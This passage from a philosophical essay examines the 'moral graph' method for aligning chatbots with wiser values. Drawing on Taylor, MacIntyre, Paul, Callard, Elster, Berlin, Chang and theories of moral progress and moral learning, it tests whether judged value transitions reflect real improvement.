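Like Taylor, the method compares values in pairs, examines the move from one to the other, and does not claim that any value is final. It departs from him by using PageRank to select one top value for a whole context. Taylor says that an argument for moving from X to Y is addressed to people who hold X, and that it may imply nothing for someone with a third, independent view. So if no chain of arrows leads from a person's value to the top value, Taylor's argument gives that person no reason to accept it.

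A larger difference is who is being persuaded. When a social worker tells Pete that he secretly thinks the eldest deserves more, Pete can say no. He may be angry because his father drinks, in which case the interpretation is wrong and the argument fails. The narrator of a transition story can't disagree, because GPT-4 wrote both the interpretation and the narrator's acceptance of it.

A participant who says that the narrator became wiser is therefore judging that, if discipline was really about achievement for the narrator, the narrator learned something. The arrow from discipline to curiosity doesn't record that condition. A sergeant who values discipline for other reasons could agree with the participant and still have no reason to give it up.

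Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that participants read stories close to their own values, so many of the people judging the discipline story probably cared about something similar. These participants could reject an interpretation that sounded false to them. Their judgments partly substitute for Pete's own answer, but they were still answering a question about the narrator.

The follow-up survey came closer to what Taylor had in mind, because it asked participants about their own values. The paper's main text describes the 89% result as the share of participants who found their value's position fair, but an appendix describes it as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. These claims differ, because someone can accept that a process was fair without being persuaded by its result. If the appendix is right, the survey is the trial's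 best evidence of gains in Taylor's sense.

In the same appendix, the "Religious Adherence" card's branch of the graph leads to a winning value called "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT would consider a user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Taylor might defend this move on the grounds that the participant behind the card already valued growth in faith. But her own history seems closer to a move in the opposite direction. She said that when she was at college she would have had an abortion, being "more concerned about myself", and that she now looks to the Bible for guidance. She could plausibly say that she became wiser by moving from personal conscience to obedience.

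Discipline and curiosity raise the same difficulty. A musician who followed her enthusiasm through six instruments and mastered none might discover that practicing scales every day gave her what she had wanted. If readers found this as convincing as the astronomy story, the asymmetry condition would fail, though it might still hold in a narrower context, such as motivating a bored ten-year-old. Comparing a story with its reverse would be a simple experiment, but the paper doesn't describe asking participants to do this, so a "yes" to one story supplies only half of what Taylor requires.

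Klingefjord and colleagues suggest they might one day replace the generated stories with real ones from users' conversations. This would help, because a real person would at least have had the chance to reject an interpretation that didn't fit. Participants would still be judging a stranger, but the stranger's reasons would no longer be made up by a language model.

### Is this conservative, or relativist?

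Taylor argues that moral argument can start from what people already accept and still challenge much of it, because people are committed to more than they have spelled out. He is replying to John Stuart Mill's complaint that moral theories based on intuition froze our everyday principles in place. Taylor's example is the status of women. Once people could imagine women as equals, they had some reason to accept equality, because they already thought that human beings were especially important. Opponents had to reply "but unfortunately" and claim that the order of things required women to have other roles, or that women were less capable. Critics could test such claims, and many turned out to be false. Argument put the opponents on the defensive, though Taylor doesn't say that it alone changed women's position.

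This is a good defence of Taylor's kind of reasoning but a weaker defence of the method. In the trial, GPT-4 did much of the work of spelling out what two values were "really about". If it tends to suggest familiar interpretations, the graph may be conservative even though Taylor's reasoning isn't.

The charge of relativism applies more directly to MacIntyre, who writes that there are "rationalities rather than rationality". He thinks people learn to reason within a tradition and can't step outside all traditions to judge between them. Corfield retells his example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to both the Irish and the English communities. The Irish call one place Doire Colmcille, St Columba's oak grove, and believe it could never become anyone's private property. The English call it Londonderry and see their settlement there as a legitimate acquisition. If each community judges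 by its own standards, "the best account so far" may seem to mean only the best account for its own members.

MacIntyre answers that a tradition can fail by its own standards, as Aristotelian physics did, and that a rival may explain the failure better than the tradition's own members can. Lutz adds that MacIntyre rejects the more radical claims of historicism because he holds that an enquiry can be rational only if it pursues truth. Taylor likewise describes the better view as "less false". A view can beat its known rivals and still be incorrect, as a realist may object, but MacIntyre never claims otherwise, and the same is true of scientific theories.

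Taylor concedes more about disputes between distant cultures. He says we have almost no understanding of what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs, and that when people share too little, practical reason may be powerless. Relativism might be true of some disputes, and we can find out only by trying to argue. He considers men who believe that family honour can oblige them to kill a female relative. They are hard to persuade if they treat their idea of honour as beyond question, but they might be persuaded if they notice that other societies define honour differently and that it also has to fit with other demands, such as those of God.

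To get that far, they would have to see their own society as one among many. Taylor doubts that argument alone can bring people to this point, but he calls the step an "epistemic gain". He adds that those who take it may be unhappier and may lose something valuable. So by Taylor's standard, someone who still misses the old way of life, and has good reason to, may have learned something. The method's definition wouldn't count this as an upgrade, because it requires that a person no longer need the old value.

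## Can people tell from the inside that their values have improved?

Someone who comes to value curiosity over discipline will probably judge the change by their new values and approve of it, and so would someone who changed in the opposite direction. Approval is evidence of improvement only if people whose values got better approve more often than people whose values got worse. Suppose 95% of people whose values got better are glad they changed, and so are 90% of people whose values got worse. If both kinds of change are equally common, learning that someone is glad raises the chance that their values improved from 50% to just over 51%.

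1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which makes some people kinder and more generous and others harsher and more callous. A veteran who has become callous may not feel that he has lost anything, and may just think he used to be naive.

### People tend to think they have improved

Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, asked students to rate their study skills, then gave some of them a study-skills course and kept the others on a waiting list. Afterwards, the students who had taken the course remembered their original ratings as lower than they were, while those on the waiting list did not. The course made no difference to grades, but the students who took it could feel they had improved because they remembered rating their earlier skills lower than they had.

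Escobedo and Adolphs (2010), in *Becoming a Better Person*, found something similar for moral behaviour rather than study skills. When people recalled times they had behaved well or badly, the bad deeds tended to be older. These people may really have improved, but we would also expect this pattern if people prefer to attribute their faults to a former self. The study had no independent record of their behaviour to check whether they had improved.

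Molouki and colleagues (2020), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, found that people see moral traits and personality as the most central parts of themselves. People also regard a change for the worse as more drastic than a change for the better, because they expect to develop in a good direction and getting worse doesn't fit their picture of who they are. Someone with that expectation will find it easy to see almost any change in their values as growth.

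People also tend to think they have more or less finished changing. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. About 2,700 of them rated how important values such as security and pleasure were to them. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared, for example, 40-year-olds looking back with 30-year-olds looking forward over the same decade of life. At every age, those looking back remembered more change than the younger group expected. In another study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a present-day concert by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

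One objection is that people may exaggerate how much they used to differ, as the students in the study-skills experiment did. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked this against an American survey that had tested the same adults about ten years apart. The change people remembered roughly matched the change the survey had measured, while the change people predicted was smaller. But this check covered personality, not values. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that people's predictions can understate the change they expect. Suppose someone rates pleasure at 5 and thinks that in ten years they are equally likely to rate it 4 or 6. Their best guess is 5, so their predicted change comes out as zero, even though they expect to change by a point.

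Even if the illusion is real, it concerns how much people change, not whether they improve. But it gives us reason to distrust the feeling of having finally worked out what matters, because people seem to have that feeling at 30, 40 and 50.

### When the judge changes too

In the philosopher L. A. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your vampire friends love their new lives and tell you that you can't understand why until you join them. They may be right, but vampires have a reputation for manipulating people, and Paul adds that the bite itself may have distorted what they want.

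Paul calls becoming a vampire a "transformative experience". Such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which no description could have done, and changes what they most care about or how they define themselves. Real examples can include having a child, joining the military and moving to a very different country. Paul is mainly interested in how anyone can rationally choose such an experience in advance. But it is also hard to judge the change afterwards, because the experience that lets a person compare two ways of living may alter the standard they use to compare them.

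Many philosophers think Paul underestimates what people can know in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Harman's argument that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what they saw. It seems rational to look. This is a good argument if looking doesn't change people's standards, but everyone who has become a vampire also recommends it, and becoming one may have changed their standards.

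Paul's problem hardly arises for discipline and curiosity, since most adults have lived by some of each. It is more serious for religious conversion or parenthood. The Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a collaborator, Xie, plan to survey expectant parents before and after the birth, to see whether they feel they learned something profound that they couldn't have learned otherwise. With answers from before the birth, the researchers won't have to rely on parents' memories. But parents can feel they learned something profound even if their values didn't improve.

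A person's earlier self is no better placed than their later self to judge whether their values have improved. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He asks his wife to regard him as dead if he ever loses his ideals. Decades later, the rich landowner may say that he simply grew up. The young man distrusts the change and the landowner is satisfied with it, but each is applying his own values.

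Other philosophers appeal to an imaginary judge who knows everything relevant. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, explains the idea that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, the various lives you could lead. Rosati rejects it, and so does David Sobel, whose 1994 argument the writer gwern outlines in *Against utilitarianism*. Sobel considers a judge who lives the possible lives one after another, but a judge who remembers ten years in a monastery won't experience a casino as a gambler does. If the judge instead forgets each life before starting the next, they may give one verdict as a monk and the opposite one as a gambler. Gwern replies that Sobel wants a judge who never makes mistakes, which is too much to ask of any moral system. This is fair, but converts' mistakes are likely to favour whatever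 they converted to.

John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know and can appreciate both, and going with the majority if they disagree. He thought such people clearly prefer pleasures that use their higher faculties, even when those bring more discontent. In his view, a fool might disagree because he has known only one of the two pleasures.

Mill saw a difficulty in the many people who are full of noble enthusiasm when young but become lazy and selfish later, since they seem to know both sides. He answered that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they settled for the lower ones. He compared this capacity to a tender plant that dies without nourishment.

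This is plausible for some people, but it makes the test very hard to fail, because Mill can disqualify anyone who prefers the lower pleasure. People who prefer the higher pleasure may also have lost the ability to enjoy the lower one. A music critic who despises the songs she danced to at sixteen may have better taste now, or she may no longer be able to enjoy a good tune. To use Mill's test fairly, we would need to check that a judge can still appreciate both pleasures, and we couldn't use the judge's choice as evidence. Taylor objects separately that a bare preference, even an expert's, can't show that one pleasure is higher than another.

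The same difficulty affects the "no longer need" condition that Klingefjord and colleagues set for a wiser value. People can stop needing a value because they have found something better, or because they can no longer see what was good about it.

### Changes people work for, and changes behind their backs

Most people's values change gradually. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) describes someone trying to learn to love classical music. The learner tries to please her teacher, promises to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out, and pinches herself to stay awake. Callard calls this "aspiration". The learner already has some idea that the music is valuable, and knows that her idea is incomplete.

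Callard argues that people can't acquire values just by approving of them. If someone asks whether something she values is valuable, she relies on that value in answering. If she sets it aside, she learns only what someone without it should think, and she is not that person. New values also can't follow from old ones, because then they wouldn't really be new. Callard's solution is that the aspiring person looks up to the person she hopes to become and measures herself by that person's standards. She acts on what Callard calls "proleptic" reasons, which Thomason, in a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, describes as provisional reasons that reflect an indirect grasp of some good. The full justification comes only at the end, when she can say that this was what she had been seeking all along.

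Besides asking whether people approve of the change afterwards, we can now ask whether they sensed that something was missing and worked to understand it. The vampire's victim did neither. But a recruit to an extremist group may also study hard, struggle with doubts, admire the senior members and eventually say that this was what he had always been looking for. Callard is explaining how people can take part in changing their own values, which they can do even when the change is for the worse.

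Jon Elster studied changes that people don't notice themselves making. In a fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls the fox's new attitude an "adaptive preference", which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so it seems wrong to use his opinion to justify keeping them from him. A utilitarian who cares only about satisfying wants, however, would say the fox loses nothing by going without them.

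Some people deliberately learn to want what they can have, and that often seems sensible. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, asks how they differ from the fox who calls grapes sour because he can't reach them. Colburn's answer is that the true explanation of the fox's preference *has* to stay hidden from him. If he realised that he called the grapes sour only because they were out of reach, he could no longer explain his preference by their sourness. Colburn calls this "covert influence". It requires more than an unconscious change, because nobody consciously decides to be hungry either. Colburn thinks covert influence is also at work in subliminal advertising and in the cult member who gives a rapturous account of seeing the light.

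Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, argues against Elster that people can adjust their desires to what is possible and still be autonomous and rational. Colburn partly agrees, since people who knowingly adjust their desires pass his test. That test shows only whether a preference is a person's own, so a preference that fails it may still be a good one.

### Five tests

These accounts, together with Taylor's, suggest five questions to ask about a change of values besides whether the person is happy with it.

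One test is whether the new value explains what was wrong with the old one. A mere change of taste fails this test, but conspiracy theories can pass it because they readily explain why everyone who disagrees fails to see the truth. An explanation should count for more if something could have shown it to be false.

One test is whether the person has kept what was worth keeping. The callous veteran fails it if he can no longer comfort a friend. But he might deny that comforting people was worth much, so someone who still holds the old value should help decide what was worth keeping.

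*Did the change come from something other than pressure, exhaustion or deceit?* Taken strictly, this test would rule out many real improvements. Even the narrator of the discipline story gave up discipline after becoming exhausted. Exhaustion can be evidence that a way of life is failing, or it can just make people accept anything that promises rest. It would help to ask again once the person has recovered.

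One test is whether people would keep the new value after learning how they came to hold it. The fox who decided the grapes were sour because he couldn't reach them would not. A cinema-goer who learns that a subliminal advert made them want ice cream may still want it, but needs another reason. This test is hard to apply because people are good at inventing reasons afterwards.

One test is whether the earlier self could have come to see the change as a gain. A change caused by Taylor's arguments, which start from what a person already accepts, would pass, and one caused by a vampire's bite would not. But if Paul is right that some things can't be understood in advance, a strict version of the test would rule out much of what people learn by becoming parents. Callard's example of the listener suggests a weaker version, in which the earlier self only has to see that there is something to learn.

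### An addict, a recruit and a violinist

For ten years, a woman has drunk heavily with friends most evenings. She values easy company, which for her means noticing when the jokes get going and people's worries start to fade. One day her daughter waits outside school for two hours because the woman is drunk. The woman is frightened and worn out, and her husband threatens to leave. She stops drinking, and being someone her daughter can rely on becomes what matters most to her.

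A student cares about fairness and makes a point of hearing both sides of an argument. After he loses his job and most of his friends, an extremist group offers him company, somewhere to live and an explanation of who is to blame. He now thinks that real fairness means defeating those people and that listening to them was a weakness, and he feels clearer about this than he has ever felt about anything.

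A violinist fails eight orchestral auditions. She starts teaching children, enjoys it, and tells everyone that playing in an orchestra makes musicians stop caring about music.

| | The drinker | The recruit | The violinist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the old error? | Yes, drinking made her worries worse | He thinks so | Only if orchestras really are like that |
| Keeps what was worth keeping? | Mostly, but she misses the company | No, he has stopped listening | Partly, she still plays |
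| Free of pressure, exhaustion and deceit? | No | No | Doubtful after eight failures |
| Survives learning its origin? | Yes, she knows exactly why she stopped | Probably not, if the friendliness was a recruiting technique | Unclear |
| Could the earlier self have seen it? | Yes, she often half agreed already | Perhaps one step at a time, but not all at once | Yes, if teaching was the gain |
| **No longer needs the old value?** | **No** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

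By most of these tests the drinker improved and the recruit got worse. The method's definition, in the last row, gives the opposite verdicts.

In the drinker's case, its defenders could say that a craving is not a need in the relevant sense. Callard mentions Harry Frankfurt's example of an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but rejects the desire. Such a person doesn't need the drug as a reason for doing anything. This reply addresses the drinker's desire for alcohol, but not what she valued about those evenings. She still needs a place where her worries fade, and being reliable doesn't give her one.

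The recruit meets the definition, because he believes the group showed him what was really important about fairness. The definition covers only what a person *considers* wiser, so it describes him correctly, but his meeting it is no evidence that he became wiser. Other people might spot the mistake, but they would need to know how the group recruited him and whom he has stopped listening to, not just how enlightened he feels.

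The violinist is the hardest to judge. She might be like the fox, or she might have discovered that she loves teaching. Elster observes that people who adapt without noticing tend to run down what they can't have, while people who adapt deliberately tend to see more good in what they can have. Colburn treats this as a common pattern and not as the real difference between the two, but it is still a useful clue, and the violinist's remark about factories suggests that she adapted without noticing. Her response to a job offer from an orchestra would be better evidence. If she accepted at once, she had never stopped wanting it. If she thought it over, admitted that it would be wonderful and stayed with her pupils, she would have a much better claim to have learned something, even though she still felt drawn to the old value.

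## What does the method assume about moral progress?

Klingefjord and colleagues say that their definition of wisdom needs no ultimate principle behind it. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which governs how people form sentences but not what they say. Both claims are partly right, since nothing in the definition itself favours curiosity over discipline. But the method still relies on four assumptions about moral progress, and philosophers dispute all of them:

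- Of two values that people hold in the same context, one is usually wiser.
- A wiser value replaces the earlier one without loss.
- Something other than taste makes a step an improvement.
- Local improvements add up to progress.

### Is one of two values usually wiser?

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that some genuine goods conflict, and that choosing between them can mean a permanent loss. A judge torn between justice and mercy may understand both perfectly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* distinguishes this view, known as value pluralism, from relativism because it doesn't imply that all values or value systems are equally true.

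Klingefjord and colleagues are more optimistic than Berlin. They think conflicts between values are often illusory, because one side is repeating a slogan or because the two values belong to different contexts. They hope many of the remaining conflicts have a balancing value that both sides can accept. They expect the rest to be about who has power over whom, and to appear as cycles in the graph. But the judge's conflict isn't about power, since one person feels both sides of it. It probably wouldn't produce a cycle either, because readers would disagree or would call mercy a separate concern, and the graph would have no arrow between the two values.

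Leaving out the arrow is the method's best reply to Berlin, and it also suits a less tragic possibility that Chang (2002) defends in *The Possibility of Parity*. Most people can't say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. If they were equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo, which seems wrong. Yet we can compare Mozart with painters, because he was clearly more creative than a hopeless one. If that painter improved in tiny steps until he matched Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one step would suddenly make comparison impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal.

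Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument resembles an ancient puzzle, in which removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is a vague word like "heap", Chang's argument probably fails in the same way. If it is precise, Elson thinks the argument either assumes its conclusion or won't persuade anyone who doubts it.

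The method doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it shouldn't draw an arrow between two values whether they are on a par or impossible to compare. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume that one of two values must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. She connects this mistake with the difficulty of aligning AI. Parity is compatible with the comprehensive values that the method borrows from her, since creativity, for example, covers both Mozart and Michelangelo without ranking one above the other.

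PageRank gives every value a number, so it ranks even values that the graph leaves unranked. Suppose curiosity and a healthy family environment apply in the same context, with no arrow between them. Two lesser values have arrows to curiosity, and one has an arrow to family environment. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, curiosity scores 0.36 and family environment 0.25. Curiosity ranks higher because GPT-4 happened to find two values that it improves on, although nobody judged it wiser than family environment.

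*The Specification Trap* (2025) uses Berlin's pluralism to criticise attempts to align AI with fixed values. It argues that a system can't leave conflicts between values open for long, because when it acts it must weigh the values implicitly, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human, and that asking every time is impractical. This is a serious problem for an AI that acts by itself, but less so for a chatbot advising a parent, who is already in the conversation and can choose.

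Specifying the context doesn't always settle which value is wiser. In Chang's view, the relative importance of two values can change even when the immediate circumstances stay the same, because it depends on what matters in the situation. For example, "when motivation is an issue" leaves open whether the parent mainly wants tonight's homework finished or wants a son who still likes learning at sixteen. Discipline might be wiser for the first aim and curiosity for the second.

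Some moral learning may also involve no new values. Okapal, a critic of Chang's arguments for comprehensive values, is sympathetic to a view like that of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people must use judgment to balance conflicting duties. If this is right, an experienced doctor could be wiser than a new one who holds the same values, and a graph of values couldn't represent the difference.

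### Does a wiser value replace the old one without loss?

Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), contrasted conflicts between duties with conflicts between beliefs. If you think a shop shuts at five and learn that it shuts at six, you drop the old belief. But suppose you promised to go to your daughter's school play and spent the evening at the hospital with your father instead. You did the right thing, but you still owe her an explanation and probably an apology. Philosophers call what is left over a "moral remainder". Williams discusses Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter so that the Greek fleet could sail, and who might lie awake afterwards even if he was sure he had acted for the best.

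The definition requires that a person "no longer need" the old value, which treats values more like beliefs about opening hours. Its defenders could reply that the definition concerns only what people need in order to choose, so they can choose by the new value and still feel regret. They could add that a value that balances others also keeps them, as respect keeps both honesty and tact.

This works for balancing but not so well for clarifying. The move from discipline to curiosity was supposed to be an upgrade because curiosity would serve the same sense of achievement, but only the discipline card mentions achievement. If a developer scored replies against the curiosity card alone, a reply that got the boy excited about planets and ignored his homework could score very well. A developer could easily check each arrow for this problem by comparing the two lists and asking what happened to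 the items that disappeared.

Lowney, in *Robust Moral Realism*, suggests accepting the loss instead. Discussing a book by Charles Taylor and Hubert Dreyfus, Lowney argues that a new way of understanding or living usually does lose some benefits of the old one, which people give up for something more adequate overall. This seems much more realistic. It also fits the question in the trial, since a participant can say that someone became wiser but also think they lost something. The arrows therefore don't depend on replacement without loss, although the formal definition and the plan to judge an AI's replies by a single winning card do.

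### What makes a step an improvement?

Edelman and colleagues want a model of values that can tell progress, such as society's move from accepting slavery to rejecting it, from arbitrary change. They propose formal signs of improvement, such as a new value correcting an error or omission in the old one. However, a defender of slavery could claim to have made the same kind of correction: "I used to think that everyone deserved the same treatment, until I realised I had overlooked the natural differences between people."

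We reject this story because its claims about natural differences are false, and because no such difference would justify owning someone. These are judgments about content. Edelman and colleagues say that more general moral principles support the rejection of slavery. A principle can be general without being ultimate, so this doesn't contradict the claim that the method needs no final justification. But it does mean that the grammar alone can't identify progress, and that participants have to supply these judgments and principles.

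How to interpret the voters' judgments depends on one's view of morality. A moral realist would say that whether the move from discipline to curiosity is a gain in wisdom doesn't depend on the votes. On this view, the votes are evidence, and even a unanimous vote could be wrong. Lowney compares recognizing that abolishing slavery was right to recognizing that Einstein's theories describe the universe better than Newton's.

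Moral realists have to explain why people's sense of what is wise would track moral truths. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that challenge our values by pointing to their evolutionary origins. If people admire loyalty because loyal groups survived, their agreement may come from shared ancestry rather than insight.

A constructivist thinks a step is an improvement because it results from a suitable procedure, so there is no independent fact for the procedure to discover. Edelman and colleagues lean this way when they ask whether a value is an improvement from the perspective of the person who holds it or of the moral community. The trial's flaws are more serious on this view. A realist can treat a misleading story as a source of error, which better surveys would reduce. For a constructivist, an arrow has only as much authority as the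 procedure behind it, and it is hard to believe that a majority vote on a hundred-word story by GPT-4 could make one value wiser than another. A constructivist would want participants to hear objections, learn the relevant facts and answer to the people their choice affects.

A relativist takes the arrow to mean that the move is an improvement by the standards of one group, Americans in 2023. If a survey elsewhere produced the opposite arrow, both arrows could be correct. Merging the two graphs would then make no sense, because each would reflect a different group's standards.

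All three could run the same survey and draw the same arrow. The mechanism assumes only that people can be mistaken when they call a change a gain. Even a relativist can accept this, because people sometimes misapply their own group's standards. If the designers want the graph to guide an AI that people everywhere use, they also have to explain why one group's arrows should count for everyone else.

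### Do local improvements add up?

Klingefjord and colleagues describe the graph as a map of moral learning and hope to use it to find the "forward edge" of wisdom. For this to work, its steps must add up to an overall improvement, not just look like gains one at a time.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams's account of moral progress suits the method best. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), she argues that people's moral beliefs progress when they gain a deeper understanding of concepts they already have. Such progress is local and does not require a final goal. A parent who realises what discipline was for would be a small example.

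Moody-Adams distinguishes progress in beliefs from progress in practices, and an arrow in the graph can record only progress in beliefs. Progress in practices requires people to act on their better understanding or build it into their institutions. She also thinks past societies did wrong mainly because people refused to examine their practices, not because they lacked the right moral ideas. Slave owners, for example, had the concept of justice. If she is right, adding wiser values to the graph may do little unless something also makes people examine their practices.

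In *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher holds that people make moral progress by solving problems. We can recognise progress away from a problem without knowing what the ideal society would look like, much as engineers can improve an engine without knowing what the perfect one would look like. This supports the designers' claim that they need no ultimate principle. It also suggests testing whether families who move from discipline to curiosity have less trouble over homework, which the trial didn't do.

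Kitcher also sets conditions for moral enquiry, which should ideally include everyone affected, use the best available information, and have participants who take one another's interests seriously. The trial met the first condition unevenly. On the abortion question, participants in 60 conversations said they had had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 distinct values, and 22% of them, or about 13, led to the most common value, "Informed Autonomy". But no ten-year-old had a say on how to get ten-year-olds to behave. A child might have told the adults that he hated both the drilling and the attempts to make fractions interesting.

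Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell are more worried about moral progress reversing. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that people tend to extend moral concern to outsiders when they feel secure and to withdraw it under threat from disease or hostile groups. A frightened population could therefore judge that someone who stopped caring about foreigners had become wiser, and might find that person's explanation entirely convincing: "I used to be naive about strangers, and then I understood what loyalty really means." A new survey would add this judgment to the graph as just another arrow. Comparing surveys from calm and frightened times could reveal the change, but the graph has no rule for deciding which of them to trust.

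Buchanan and Powell also describe kinds of progress that the graph leaves out. One is living up to values that people already hold. Another is "demoralization", in which people stop treating something harmless, such as sex before marriage, as a moral matter. An arrow has to end at another value, so the graph can't easily show someone learning that no special value was needed.

None of these accounts requires each local gain to bring a society closer to one best set of values. The designers can therefore keep the judgments that one value is wiser than another in a given context without assuming an overall ranking of values. It is harder to say whether long chains of approved steps could be trusted to guide an AI beyond human wisdom.

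### A rival standard: wide reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers would instead justify a change of values through wide reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls introduced and Norman Daniels developed. People using it adjust their beliefs until they fit together. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, recommends the method for AI and describes its three parts: judgments that people make calmly and with relevant information, moral principles that would explain those judgments, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. People can revise any part to fit the others.

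Suppose a father is confident that shouting at his ten-year-old son is wrong, and also believes that children must learn to do dull work. Good research on what makes children persist at boring tasks might lead him to keep requiring dull work but enforce it differently, or to decide that ten is too young for it. He would be justified because his beliefs would then support one another, and some of them would rest on evidence that doesn't depend on his moral views.

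An arrow in the moral graph rests on much less than a judgment reached through reflective equilibrium. That can be an advantage, because two people may agree that one step was a gain while disagreeing about nearly everything else. But it also leaves people unable to catch a mistake by checking the arrow against their other beliefs. Brophy recalls Rawls's point that the will of the majority may seem just until it conflicts with our conviction that people have a right to freedom of conscience. If most participants approved a story in which someone stopped tolerating a minority religion, the paper's majority rule would produce an arrow, whereas reflective equilibrium would give people a reason to remove it because it conflicts with that conviction.

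The rival method also has critics, who say that it makes existing prejudices look justified, that hardly anyone could complete it, and that different people could reach different but equally coherent equilibria. Brophy replies that independent evidence can correct prejudices, that an approximate equilibrium can be good enough, and that we can compare equilibria as scientists compare theories. The last reply would not satisfy Berlin, since two people could know all the same facts and still balance justice and mercy differently.

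The two standards could work together if participants saw arrows that seem to conflict, along with relevant evidence, and then revised their answers. The trial Klingefjord and colleagues describe had no such stage. Its graph combined judgments from hundreds of people, and nobody had to accept all of them at once.

### What the method can do without

The survey and its arrows assume only that some values are wiser than others in some contexts, and that people can be wrong about which. The formal definition also assumes that nothing worth keeping is lost in moving to the wiser value. Using PageRank to choose one winner assumes that the values can be ranked even where participants gave no ranking. The hope of finding the forward edge of wisdom also requires that successive steps to wiser values amount to overall progress, and a graph meant for everyone requires a standard of wisdom that holds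 beyond the group that made it.

Without the more disputed assumptions, the method would still produce a list of changes that a particular group mostly regarded as learning. A developer could use the list to drop the values that most of the group thought people should outgrow and keep the rest. For this to work, the graph would need to mark pairs that participants compared but declined to rank, to distinguish them from pairs that GPT-4 never selected. A chatbot asked the homework question could then explain that some parents start from the child's interests and others from how the family gets on, and ask which the parent is more worried about.

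## How do people learn morally from experience?

Klingefjord and colleagues describe a move to a wiser value as moral learning. Psychologists often use the phrase more broadly, for any change, good or bad, in moral judgment or behaviour that comes from experience. In this sense, a boy who lies more because he finds that lying keeps him out of trouble has undergone moral learning.

In *Moral Learning*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2017) is stricter and uses "learning" only for cases of success. To define success, he looks for features that rival moral theories share instead of picking one theory. Moral judgments should be impartial, general, consistent and independent of anyone's authority. They should also take account of harm and benefit to the people affected, and guide what a person thinks and does. An edge is also supposed to mark success, because learning a bad lesson doesn't make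 a person wiser.

Most experiments test how people learn which actions lead to results they already want, whereas an upgrade changes what a person looks for. A mother who discovers that stickers get her child to practice spelling has learned a technique, but her values may not have changed. So the research is relevant to edges only if learning what works can change what people care about.

### Habits and forecasts

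In *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), the psychologist Fiery Cushman applies a distinction from machine learning to morality. "Model-free" learners keep a running estimate of how well each action tends to turn out, without any idea of why. After each attempt, they move the estimate part of the way towards the actual result. In Cushman's example, a learner expects 1.3, gets 2.0 and revises the estimate to 1.5.

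Suppose these numbers measure how well an evening goes when a mother lets her son read about planets before his spelling. The evening beats her estimate by 0.7, which is the "prediction error". She adds two sevenths of the error to her estimate:

1.3 + 2/7 × (2.0 − 1.3) = 1.5

If the next evening is also worth 2.0, the error is only 0.5 and the estimate rises to about 1.64. She doesn't have to remember any particular evening, and recent ones count for more than old ones.

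"Model-based" learners predict the results of each action and choose the one with the best expected results. If the school cancels the spelling test, a model-based learner can change plans at once, while a model-free learner has to find out by trial and error that the drill no longer helps. But working through every consequence is slow, and impossible when there are many options.

Model-free learning can also make a means feel like an end. An action that regularly leads to a reward comes to seem rewarding itself, and so does whatever leads to that action. Cushman describes rats that learned to press a lever for food and, under some conditions, kept pressing it when they were full. Similarly, someone whose routines once earned good marks might still value routine decades after their last exam. This may be how some people came to value discipline for its own sake, although the trial provides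 no evidence about that.

In 2012, Cushman and three colleagues had participants perform pretend harms, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table, and measured the narrowing of their blood vessels, a bodily sign of aversion. The reaction was stronger in people who performed these acts than in people who watched them or made similar but harmless movements. Nobody expected any harm, so the aversion seems to be a response to doing the act, not to its results.

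Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, explains where an aversion to hitting people could come from. Young children who hit people see their victims' distress and get punished, and adults tell them that hitting is wrong. Crockett thinks model-based reasoning can then retrain habits, because people can imagine an outcome and adjust their feelings about the action without performing it. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people rely more on model-free learning when trying not to hurt others than when trying not to hurt themselves.

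Habits can't be the whole of moral learning, since experience also puts people off cleaning drains, which nobody thinks is wrong. A purely model-free improvement would also fit the moral graph badly, because the definition of a wiser value requires a reason. A teacher might become much wiser through thousands of small corrections without knowing what changed, and so have no transition story to tell.

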